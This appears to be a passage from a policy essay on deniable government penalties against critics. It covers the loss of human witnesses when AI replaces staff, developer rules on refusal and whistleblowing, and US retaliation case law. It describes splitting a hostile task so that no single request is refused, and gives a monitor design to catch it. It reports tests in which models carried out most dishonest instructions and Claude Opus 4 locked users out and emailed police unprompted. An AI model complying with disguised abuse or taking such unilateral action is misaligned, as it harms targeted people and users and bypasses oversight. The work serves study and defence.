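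The directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields. Data protection is one of them, so an employee who reported a secret list like the Dutch tax authority's would probably qualify for protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act from August 2026. But the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a missing log isn't yet a reportable breach. A clerk who delays a critic's building permit may break only national law, in which case the whistleblower is protected only if the country has extended the protection to such breaches.

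### How often people report, and what it costs them

Surveys differ widely on how often people who report misconduct face retaliation. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2020 survey of American employees, 86% of those who had seen misconduct said they reported it, and 79% of those who reported said they suffered retaliation. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. In a large study of Australian public servants, published in 2008, about 78% of those who had reported wrongdoing said their managers and colleagues treated them well or no differently afterward.

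These figures are self-reported, and respondents may count an informal chat with a friendly manager as a report, or a chilly meeting as retaliation. The surveys also leave out people who never recognized the wrongdoing as such.

In an experiment that Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published in 2012, a researcher asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write a letter encouraging friends to take part in a plainly unethical study. The students could report the study to an ethics committee using a form and a mailbox in the next room. About 77% wrote the letter, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. When the team described the situation to other students, 65% predicted that they would report it. The students in the experiment had no career at stake, but they also had not known the people in charge for long and had little time to think, so the reporting rate in an office could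 be higher or lower.

Small penalties are probably among the least reported wrongs. In the MSPB's survey, employees said that saving lives would matter more to their decision to report than any punishment or reward for themselves, and that it mattered whether the agency would act on the report. Nobody's life depends on an extra document request, and an employee may doubt that a manager would act on a report of one. The FEMA crew had a written order naming a presidential candidate ten days before an election, yet at least five members recorded skipping homes because of it.

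The political situation can also change around employees who report something. In August 2025, more than 190 FEMA employees warned Congress that the Trump administration had left the country unprepared for a major disaster. Democrats on the House Transportation Committee soon alleged that the administration was retaliating against the employees.

### When one administrator edits a prompt

Replacing staff with software leaves fewer people who might report an abuse and fewer whose cooperation an operator needs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this argument about leaders who seize power after replacing staff with AI loyal only to them. Such a coup would take AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, but a scheme to delay permits would require far less capability.

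Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that civil servants slow down sudden changes in ordinary administration, for better or worse, because they are numerous and usually outlast presidents. If software did their work, a leader could redirect a welfare program to favor one group over another "with a single prompt change". Schneier and Sanders concede that a new government could use the same power to carry out what its voters wanted.

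In the FEMA case, CNN counted 11 people on Washington's crew, and all of them needed to hear the instruction to skip homes with Trump signs for it to work. If software had planned the crew's route, an administrator could have added a sentence telling it to leave out homes with Trump signs in street photographs. The crew would then have received a list with those addresses missing. Since crews never visit every house, nobody on the street would have had much reason to ask why some were skipped.

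Some people could still find out, though most of them would have to look.

| Possible witness | What they could see | Why they might miss it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains the system | The prompt and its earlier versions | Reads only the parts that need fixing |
| Colleague who approves changes | The new sentence before it takes effect | May answer to the administrator |
| Contractor that runs the software | Settings, records and requests for help | Wants to keep the contract |
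| Vendor of the language model | Possibly the prompts customers send | Privacy terms may keep its staff from reading them |
| Front-line staff | Odd results, such as missing addresses | See one case at a time and not the instruction |

Losing witnesses matters a lot if each one is unlikely to speak. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 10% chance of reporting it, close to the rate in the Amsterdam experiment, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 69% for 11 people, 27% for three and 10% for one. People in the same office don't decide independently. They may share fears, or one complaint may encourage others, so the advantage of a large group could be smaller or larger.

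On the other hand, an engineer who does notice a hostile instruction in the prompt has much better evidence than a clerk who remembers a conversation. The FEMA complaint stalled until headquarters learned of the screenshots, and a copy of the prompt would be at least as convincing. The engineer can also show that the instruction applied to thousands of cases, while a crew member knows about a few streets. Technical staff do sometimes come forward, as the IT employee at the labor board did.

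Contractors and vendors are less likely to report abuse. In Zhengzhou, the deputy manager of a data company helped carry out the red-code scheme. A vendor that reports one government customer may lose others, and its staff may not know enough about the program to recognize an improper instruction. An instruction to "give extra scrutiny to organizations on this list," for example, could be a lawful response to fraud. But vendors can hold records that an agency would rather not show, and a contract can require them to keep those records and give them to an auditor. The contract should also cover what happens to the records when it ends, which is when the FEMA records became unavailable.

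Replacing staff with software also removes some of the people who commit abuses. Washington was an employee acting without authority from above, and software that sent crews to every damaged home would have given her less discretion to misuse. So automation may well reduce petty abuse by individual clerks while making abuse by administrators and leaders easier to hide. The benefits office can keep some protection against abuse from above by requiring two people from different units to approve every change to a prompt, at least one of them from outside the administrator's chain of command. This guarantees a witness to each approved change, but leaders who appoint both people could choose two who won't object.

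FEMA no longer sends crews door to door, so crew leaders can't tell workers to skip a house. Staff now help survivors at fixed sites that state and local officials choose "through a data-informed approach". If someone chose the sites to disadvantage a neighborhood, staff at the sites would see only the people who came, and the few officials and analysts who picked the locations might be the only ones who knew the reason.

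## Can the AI system itself refuse or raise an alarm?

A language model that replaces staff receives the orders they used to carry out. Suppose an administrator at the benefits office adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be strict with members of the small-business party. The model processes that instruction with every file. It could refuse, flag the instruction to somebody inside the agency, or report it to somebody outside.

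To refuse, the model only has to identify the instruction as wrong. But the operator is usually the only person who sees the refusal, and can reword the request. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each new wording is an independent try, the operator has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A refusal can also hurt the applicant. If the office sends every file that the model won't process to a manual queue, party members will wait longer than everyone else, and the operator may have wanted only that delay.

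The model can raise a useful flag inside the agency only if it has enough context to tell a hostile instruction from a lawful one and can reach someone who isn't part of the scheme, such as an inspector general. A flag that goes to the administrator who wrote the hostile instruction is no better than a refusal.

Reporting to a regulator or a journalist takes the most knowledge, because the model would have to judge whether the conduct is illegal, whether the evidence is genuine and which authority is responsible. It would also need a tool such as email to send the report, and nobody can take back a mistaken one.

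### What developers tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and that it will not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". A campaign of deniable penalties would seem to violate both commitments. But they appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, and the detailed instructions to the model restrict operators less.

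Under those instructions, OpenAI's fixed rules take priority, followed by OpenAI's messages, the developer who builds a product on the model, and the person using the product. An agency that runs its own benefits software is the developer, so the model should obey it unless a higher-ranking rule forbids the instruction, and the person applying for benefits may not be in the conversation.

Some of the higher rules limit the agency. The model should operate within the law, refuse to help with illegal conduct, and decline to produce hateful content about protected groups. If the operator openly states a bad purpose, the model should refuse even a request it would otherwise accept. But when the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should assume good intentions and comply, and it should never ask about the purpose to decide whether to refuse. The model should therefore refuse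 a prompt to "make life difficult for these critics", but it would probably comply with "apply enhanced verification to the attached list".

In two of the Spec's examples, the model should leave out the exclusion when asked for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, but should write the advertisement as requested when it excludes parents. A private list of people who annoyed the director is more like the parents example than the race one. Political parties are harder to place because the Spec's list of protected groups doesn't mention them but ends with "etc."

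OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt the goal of enforcing laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. The company does its own automated monitoring instead. After human review, it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A small penalty, such as a third request for proof of identity, would not meet that standard.

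OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly cover teenagers, false premises and being clear about the model's abilities, and they mention no change to the rules on persecution or whistleblowing. The rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests to measure how well the models follow the Spec.

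Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, points out that people who seize or abuse power have usually needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether the people using it are acting openly. The last test is useful here because deniable penalties depend on secrecy.

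Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to treat a business or agency that deploys it somewhat like a trusted employer, and to follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. It forbids the business or agency to turn Claude against the people using it, for example through illegal discrimination. An applicant whose file Claude reads in the background isn't a user, so she has to rely on Claude's more general concern for other people. Anthropic concedes that it could in principle be right for an AI to expose severe misconduct, but it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough, so it asks Claude to basically rule out doing so without authorization. Claude may use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has set up.

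Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The code is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

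These rules mainly defend against an AI that escapes human control. A rule that a model must accept human control doesn't protect the victim when the human in control is abusing the system. The ban on hidden reasoning could be more useful, because a model that writes "this applicant is on the list, so I should look for a problem" leaves evidence. OpenAI shows developers at most a summary of its models' reasoning, so an agency's auditor might need the company's help to read the full version.

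### How often do models carry out dishonest instructions?

The 2025 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* give some idea of what happens without strong rules. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
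|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who had to write "if the roll is 2, report 6" could hardly deny what they were doing, while those who used the dial could get the same money without asking the program to lie. The 15% figure is a little harsh because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even one notch toward profit. But a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same results.

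An agency's leader could do something similar with a goal such as "reduce the number of complaints that reach the director". If a model that screens claims finds that people complain less while they have an open request for documents, it may send more requests to those who complain most. Because the leader never asks anyone to punish critics, the model never receives an instruction that it ought to refuse.

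The next experiments compared people with language models. The researchers had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language, then gave those instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. A second version used taxes instead of dice. Participants had to declare their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two versions, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they were paid to comply.

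Real officials may be more obedient than the experiment's participants, because a clerk who refuses a supervisor risks a job, while the participants risked a bonus. At least five members of the FEMA crew followed an improper order. So the gap in obedience between software and staff could be smaller in an office than in the experiment.

The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did little to stop the three newer models from cheating at dice. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own message. The same ban was less effective in the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. In an agency, the operator usually writes both the message and the standing instructions, and a hostile operator won't add a sentence that forbids the abuse. Somebody else would have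 to insert it and check that it stays there.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Current models may refuse much more often, or they may only be better at recognizing a crude request.

A more relevant test would give a model ordinary benefits files with one of three instructions: a blunt one to delay a party's members, a veiled one ("these applicants can be difficult, so be thorough") or a neutral one. The tester would swap the parties to see whether the model protects one side more than the other. Besides counting refusals, the tester would have to compare how many document requests the model makes under each instruction, because it might accept the veiled one without comment and become slightly stricter. That comparison takes hundreds of runs.

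### Splitting the task

An operator who expects a refusal can divide the work so that the model never receives a request it would refuse. Suppose the director of a benefits office wants to burden 200 critics among its 10,000 claimants. The office already requests documents from the 500 claimants whose files are ranked most likely to contain errors.

| Request to the model | What it appears to be | What it contributes |
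|---|---|---|
| "Read last year's letters and list everyone who criticized the office" | Customer service | The names of the 200 critics |
| "Rank these files by risk", with a new column called "prior contact" | Fraud prevention | A higher rank for the people on the list |
| "Draft a polite request for whatever is missing from each of these 500 files" | Routine correspondence | A truthful reason for each letter |

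Say the new column doubles the critics' chance of being in the top 500, from 5% to 10%. About 20 critics now get a letter instead of 10. The office still sends exactly 500 letters, so ten other people no longer get one, and the rate for everyone else falls from 5% to 4.9%. Every letter asks for a document that really is missing.

No single request looks wrong, because each has a common and legitimate use. Offices need to find complaints to answer them. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should generally agree to summarize or classify text a customer supplies, even if it contains sensitive personal information. The column might even be a fair predictor, since people with messy files probably complain more. The model that drafts the letters receives only files with something missing. OpenAI accepts that some misuse is hard to prevent through the model's behavior because it depends on what people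 later do with the output, and says it handles such cases mainly through other measures.

To detect the scheme, somebody has to see that the list of critics became an input to the ranking. A monitor with access to all three requests could do this as follows:

1. Keep every list of people that the model produces, with the request that produced it.
2. Whenever the office ranks files or assigns burdens, compare the people marked in each column with the earlier lists.
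3. Flag any column that overlaps with a list based on opinions, complaints or membership.

This check would still work if the operator renamed the column. Two unrelated groups of 200 people drawn from 10,000 would share about four names by chance, so even an overlap of 50 would be very hard to explain as a coincidence. The operator could add a few hundred other names to the column to hide the pattern, but all 200 critics would still be in it, and the extra people would get more letters too.

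The monitor has to be inside the agency or have access to its records. If the director uses a different company's model for each request, no company can see that the requests are connected. If someone compiles the list by hand, or with a downloaded model on a private laptop, the monitor has nothing to compare the column with.

When the records do contain the list, an auditor can also use the 200 names to run an ordinary disparity audit. Finding 20 letters where the auditor expected 10 would give a z-score of about 3.2.

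A well-meaning analyst might have added the column from a spreadsheet of past contacts because it improved the predictions, so whoever reviews a flag should ask who added the column and what they knew about it.

### Do AI agents report wrongdoing without being asked?

Some AI systems have done so in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when it had access to email and other tools and its prompt urged it to take initiative, would frequently act against users who appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. It sometimes locked them out of computer systems or wrote to the police and the press. In one test, it emailed American regulators after finding apparent evidence that a drug company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial. The scenarios were artificial, with unusually broad permissions and blatant wrongdoing.

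*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) studied the behavior more systematically by giving AI agents ordinary office tasks with evidence of staged misconduct in the files. Some model families contacted outsiders much more often than others. Telling the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow.

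An administrative AI would probably report very little under these conditions. It processes one file at a time according to a fixed procedure, it seldom has access to email, and the operator writes its prompt. Deniable penalties are also much harder to recognize than falsified safety data. Even an agent that readily reported fraud in a test might treat a request for a claimant's payslip as routine.

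### Should they?

The best argument for AI reporting is that there may be no human witnesses left. The software processes every instruction and file, doesn't get tired, and has no career or pension to lose. If it recognizes a hostile instruction, it can raise the alarm on the first day, before most of the harm has happened. Knowing this may also deter operators from writing such instructions.

A thousand copies of one model provide little more scrutiny than one copy, because they share the same blind spots. A veiled instruction that gets past one will probably get past them all. Among 11 employees, by contrast, one may notice what the others missed or be brave enough to report it. An operator can also test different wordings on a private copy of the model until one works.

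False accusations are a more serious problem. Suppose a model reviews a million files a week and 20 of them involve real abuse. If it reports 15 of the 20 and wrongly reports one innocent file in a thousand, it will make about 1,015 accusations a week, and fewer than 2% will be correct. No regulator could investigate them all, and each false one could damage an official's reputation. Unlike a human whistleblower, who can usually explain the context and answer questions for months afterward, a model has only the file and the prompt, and may not be able to find out why the instruction was there.

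A report about the treatment of party members could also violate their privacy by revealing their incomes, illnesses and politics to an outsider who has no right to know them.

An official who wanted to get rid of a rival might also put a forged memo in the files and wait for the model to report it. OpenAI tells its models not to obey instructions that appear inside documents, which should keep a model from complying when an applicant writes "report this office to the police" in a form. But a forged memo can mislead the model with false evidence, without giving any instructions. A person could ask colleagues whether the memo was real, while the model would have to rely on other files that the forger might also have changed.

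The operator can also switch to a model that doesn't report. In an additional experiment by the team that ran the *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* studies, people who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An agency that worried about reports could run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it to be more compliant. Operators who kept a reporting model would have a reason to give it less context, which would make it worse at recognizing when to refuse.

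The objections to letting a model contact outsiders on its own initiative seem strong, at least for small penalties. Most of them are weaker if the agency has set up a channel in advance and the model uses it to send flags to someone outside the operator's chain of command. This also fits the developers' rules better. Claude may use an authorized channel, and a model that follows an agency's standing instruction to flag certain prompts is obeying its developer, not adopting law enforcement as its own goal.

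The flags would be more accurate if a separate model checked changes to prompts, lists and ranking columns instead of checking individual files. An office might make 300 such changes a year. At the same false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it would get about one false flag every three years, and at 30 times that rate it would get only nine a year. Each flag could contain the changed sentence and the name of the person who changed it, without any applicant's data. Recording the flags in a witnessed log would prevent the office from quietly deleting them.

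A hostile leadership won't set up such a channel voluntarily, so a law or the contract with the software company would have to require it. That law or contract would also have to require a record of every change of model. If an office replaces its model a week after the model raises a flag, the reason may be innocent, but an inspector should ask what it was.

The inspector can also plant test cases, as with the license plate searches. The inspector adds hostile sentences, some blunt and some veiled, to a test copy of the prompt and counts how many the AI system flags.

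## What can a court do with such evidence?

An inspector who finds a hostile sentence in a prompt can ask the agency to remove it. If the agency's leaders put it there, somebody may have to sue them. A lawsuit over Global Entry, the US program that lets vetted travelers through border control faster, shows how little a person may know when they sue.

On January 10, 2026, Nicole Cleland, a payments director at Target, was tracking immigration agents near Minneapolis with a neighborhood group. Bloomberg Law's *Woman Says Anti-ICE Activity Cost Global Entry Credentials* (2026) cites a court declaration in which she said a Border Patrol agent told her he had facial recognition and was recording her. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint* (2026), he also called her by name, accused her of "impeding" his work and threatened to arrest her. Three days later, she received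 an email saying, without giving a reason, that the Department of Homeland Security had revoked the Global Entry membership she had held since 2014.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit group, sued DHS on July 24 together with Cleland and two other observers.

| Observer | Encounter with agents | Lost membership after | Got it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicole Cleland | January 10, 2026, Minnesota | 3 days | No |
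| Jacquelyn Ivey | November 18, 2025, North Carolina | 10 days | March 17, after a news story on March 4 |
| Anna Walker | April 1, 2026, California | 5 days | April 10, a day after a reporter asked about her |

All three allege that DHS retaliated against them for peacefully watching its agents. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that runs Global Entry, denies it. A spokesperson said memberships "are not revoked because someone exercises their First Amendment rights", according to GovExec's *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (2026). The spokesperson listed several lawful grounds for revocation, including "inability to demonstrate low-risk traveler status", which is broad enough to fit almost anyone. The case was still at an early stage in late July, when *Electronic Privacy Information Center et al. v. DHS*, a page by the plaintiffs'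 law firm Hagens Berman, listed it as active before Judge Anthony Battaglia, with the complaint as the only step so far.

Three people picked in advance would be very unlikely to all lose their memberships this quickly by coincidence, but these three sued because they had lost theirs. Nobody outside DHS knows how many observers its agents identified, or how many of those observers kept their memberships.

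The complaint does suggest how it could have happened. CBP vets members continuously by searching the Automated Targeting System, a DHS platform that draws on more than a dozen federal databases. Agents can add "derogatory" records about people who made them suspicious, and a new record can lead CBP to review a membership. So an agent in Minnesota could have caused Cleland to lose her status by filing a record, even if the person who revoked it knew nothing about the protest. Only the face recognition in this account requires modern AI.

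### What a retaliation claim requires

The government can't punish protected speech even by withdrawing a privilege that nobody has a right to, so it doesn't matter that Global Entry is optional. American courts generally work through a retaliation claim in four steps:

1. The plaintiff did something the First Amendment protects. Filming officers in public usually counts, unless it interferes with their work.
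2. An official then imposed a burden that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from doing it again.
3. The protected act was a substantial or motivating factor in the official's decision.
4. If the plaintiff proves all this, the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

The last two steps come from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. Fred Doyle, a teacher, had phoned a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made at students. The Court did not want the call to make him impossible to dismiss, so it gave the board a chance to prove that it would have declined to renew his contract for the gestures alone.

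Small burdens can satisfy the second step. In *Bart v. Telford* (1982), a city employee in Illinois who had run for mayor alleged a campaign of petty harassment after she returned to work, including ridicule for bringing a birthday cake to the office. The appeals court let her claim proceed because a campaign that was "trivial in detail may have been substantial in gross". This helps a person who has suffered a delay, a third request for identification and a lost appointment, none of which would be worth a lawsuit alone. But she has to know about all of them and connect them to the same official or office. Among the observers, Cleland has stopped filming agents, while Ivey and Walker continue. Ivey and Walker shouldn't lose their claims for that reason, because the test is whether the treatment would deter an ordinary person.

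The third step is harder when several people or systems contributed to the decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about a law that protects military reservists at work, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's reports lead an unbiased manager to fire someone. If courts apply the same reasoning to Global Entry, CBP couldn't defend a revocation just by showing that the last person to handle it was neutral.

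The same-decision defense depends on whether the decision would have been the same without the bias. Nobody can know this with certainty about a human official, but it can often be tested with software. Suppose the benefits office asks a party member for a payslip, and she proves that the prompt included an instruction to be strict with members of her party. The office replies that the payslip really was missing. An expert can run her file many times with and without the instruction. If the model requests the payslip 95% of the time either way, the office has a good defense. If the rate drops to 10% without the instruction, the office will probably lose.

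The observers have an easier route too. Only the last of the eight counts in EPIC's complaint is a First Amendment claim. Most of the others rest on the Privacy Act, under which the plaintiffs would mainly have to show that DHS keeps records of their protest activity without a lawful purpose, whatever the reason for the revocations. The complaint quotes an April 2026 letter to a congressman in which the head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) confirmed that ICE collects information to identify people its officers engage with, even if they aren't arrested, and treats it as an official record. He described these people as potentially obstructing ICE's operations, so the Privacy Act's exception for authorized law enforcement may decide this part of the case.

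### A few agents or a policy?

A related case in Maine has gone further. In January 2026, agents filmed people observing arrests. One agent told Colleen Fagan that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now "considered a domestic terrorist". Another told Elinor Hilton she would go on a watchlist. Both women had video. They asked for an emergency order to stop DHS from keeping their data or retaliating against them.

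In *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Judge John Woodcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine refused to grant the restraining order. DHS had told him that the agents' threats were empty and violated department policy, and that neither woman was in a database. Woodcock noted that the government had been careful not to deny that a database existed. He found the two women's accounts detailed and credible, but not enough to establish a widespread practice. In a Los Angeles case about force against reporters and protesters, another judge had inferred such a practice from nearly 50 declarations.

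He allowed the case to continue, and the two sides agreed to a limited exchange of evidence. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) describes what the observers say they found. An agent had phoned another observer, Carlyn Williams, to warn her about a terrorism watchlist. The agent had also classified her in an investigative database, under a label redacted in the public version of the motion. The observers say this record led border officers to detain Williams and her spouse, and Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes extra screening as they returned from Canada. The agent had tried to create a similar record for Hilton but failed.

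If this is right, the government's statement in March was accurate about Hilton and Fagan but gave the judge a misleading idea of what the agents were doing. The motion also describes agents leading observers to the observers' own homes. When one team reported doing something similar, the operation's command center replied, "Take em home." DHS's official witness testified that agents may do this, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

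These are one side's claims, and they come from the agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026), much of the evidence is sealed or heavily redacted, and the newspaper asked the court in October to make it public. In late November, Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) listed no ruling on the motion.

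### When the agency gives the benefit back

An agency can often avoid a ruling by undoing the penalty. In the summer of 2026 Amanda McGonigle, a vocal critic of the Vice President, asked Judge Woodcock to order the government to let her attend an event where the Vice President was due to speak. The government then acknowledged that she could attend, so the judge saw no need for an order and denied her motion (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). The judge made no finding about how the government had treated her.

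Reversing a penalty does not always end a case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his suit continue because the government might still list him again for the same conduct. Ivey and Walker can make a similar argument, since DHS never explained why it revoked or restored their memberships.

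This matters more in federal cases because damages are rarely available. Since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), people cannot use the Constitution alone to sue individual federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation, although they can still sue state and local officials under a federal statute. So once a federal agency restores a person's benefit, there may be little more that a court can award them.

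A broad order against future retaliation is also a weak remedy. Woodcock thought the order Hilton and Fagan wanted was too vague to enforce, and he wondered how agents would recognize the two women so as to leave them alone. For deniable penalties, an order about records is more practical. A judge can tell an agency to delete a named entry or stop using a particular list, and later check whether it complied.

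### What statistics can prove

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs can use statistics as evidence of intent, and in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) the statistics were nearly enough on their own. In Hidalgo County, Texas, 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people for grand juries, so a random draw would have included about 688 Mexican Americans, but the actual number was 339. The standard deviation was about 12, so this was 29 standard deviations below the expected number.

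The Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random, and noted that the officials who chose the names had ample opportunity to discriminate. Together these facts shifted the burden to the state, which had offered no evidence to explain the gap. A large deviation is therefore not conclusive under *Castaneda*, and an agency can still answer with a confounding factor, such as the self-employed members of the small-business party.

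Ten years later, the Court was much less receptive. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After controlling for 39 other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him by five votes to four, because the study did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

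The majority distinguished jury selection from sentencing partly because every death sentence comes from a different jury weighing countless facts. Plaintiffs can argue that this reasoning doesn't apply when an administrative AI made the decisions. If one model with one prompt processed 2,000 files, the statistics describe a single decision-maker that had the same instruction in every case. No court has to accept this argument, but it seems a good one as long as nobody changed the prompt or overrode the results.

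Even then, small penalties cause a problem that *McCleskey* doesn't address. Suppose an office raises a party's rate of document requests from 5% to 8%. Across 2,000 members, luck can't explain the increase, but the targeting caused only three of every eight requests they received. If a member has to show that it probably caused hers, the statistics support a probability of only 37.5%, and a civil plaintiff usually needs more than 50%. The probability passes 50% only when the operator more than doubles the normal rate. The same-decision defense doesn't help her, because five of every eight members who received a request would have received one anyway. An operator who stays below double the normal rate could therefore be shown to have targeted the group and still defeat each member's suit for damages.

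She can get around this by rerunning her own file, which gives evidence about her case and not just the average, or by asking the court to end the practice. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), a case about university admissions, the Supreme Court said that people seeking to stop an ongoing discriminatory process don't have to prove that they would have had a better result without it.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

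In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses in Los Angeles suspected that federal prosecutors were choosing cases by race. Their lawyers reported that the defendants in all 24 such cases the public defender's office had closed in 1991 were Black, and asked for the government's records on how it chose cases. The Supreme Court refused the request because the defendants had not shown that prosecutors had spared similar suspects of other races, although the best place to find those suspects would have been the government's records.

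The Court relied partly on the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. It also worried that answering such requests would take up prosecutors' time and reveal their strategy. These concerns are reasonable when thousands of defendants might make the same accusation. But a deniable penalty produces almost no evidence until somebody sees the records, so the rule makes such penalties hard to challenge.

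*Armstrong* governs criminal prosecutions, but in most civil suits a plaintiff can demand documents and question witnesses once a judge finds the complaint plausible. For example, EFF (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let three labor unions proceed with a suit over alleged government surveillance of people's opinions online. A challenge to a federal agency's decision can be harder, because the judge normally looks only at the record the agency has compiled. To go beyond that record, plaintiffs need a strong showing of bad faith or good reason to think the record is incomplete. In the humanities case, the 27 documents didn't mention how anyone had selected the grants, and that omission was enough to justify a fuller search.

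Evidence from outside the official record can expose a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights law. Emails and testimony showed that the commerce secretary wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterward. The Supreme Court called the explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. An operator who has a language model write a new reason for each delay leaves similar evidence if the log shows that the decision came before the request for a reason.

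Judges can also lose trust in the government's account. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the kinds of conduct since January 2025 that have led courts to stop granting the administration that presumption. A plaintiff can point to that history, although an agency's false statement in one case doesn't prove that it retaliated in another.

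People can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act before they sue, and they don't need any evidence of wrongdoing to do so. In 2017, after dozens of people with Muslim names or Arab backgrounds had reported trouble with their Global Entry status, a civil rights group sued for CBP's records on revocations (American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2017)). Its legal director said that without the records it was hard to tell how many people were affected or whether there was a policy, according to Mic's *These Muslim travelers had their Global Entry cards revoked*. In June 2026 the ACLU and another group sued DHS for documents on retaliation against people who film its agents (Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*). The groups had to sue in both cases, which suggests that this route can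 be slow.

### Comparing the plaintiff with other people

In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a claim of retaliatory arrest usually fails if the police had probable cause, meaning good grounds for the arrest. The Court made an exception for people who can show, with objective evidence, that officers don't normally arrest others for the same thing. Its example was a critic of the police arrested for jaywalking.

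Sylvia Gonzalez, a 72-year-old councilwoman in Castle Hills, Texas, tried to use the exception. She had supported a petition to remove the city manager, and it ended up in her binder after a meeting, which she said was an accident. Officials had her arrested under a law against tampering with government records. She reviewed the 215 felony indictments under that law in her county over a decade and found none for anything similar. An appeals court required examples of people who had misplaced a petition and not been arrested. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Supreme Court called that requirement too strict and sent the case back.

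The ruling is useful well beyond arrests because nobody keeps a list of the times an official decided to do nothing. An applicant with a trivial error in her form can't easily find a hundred others whose identical errors the office ignored. But she may be able to show that the office hasn't held up any other file over that error in ten years. An AI log could also give her the direct comparison, since it would include the files the software let through.

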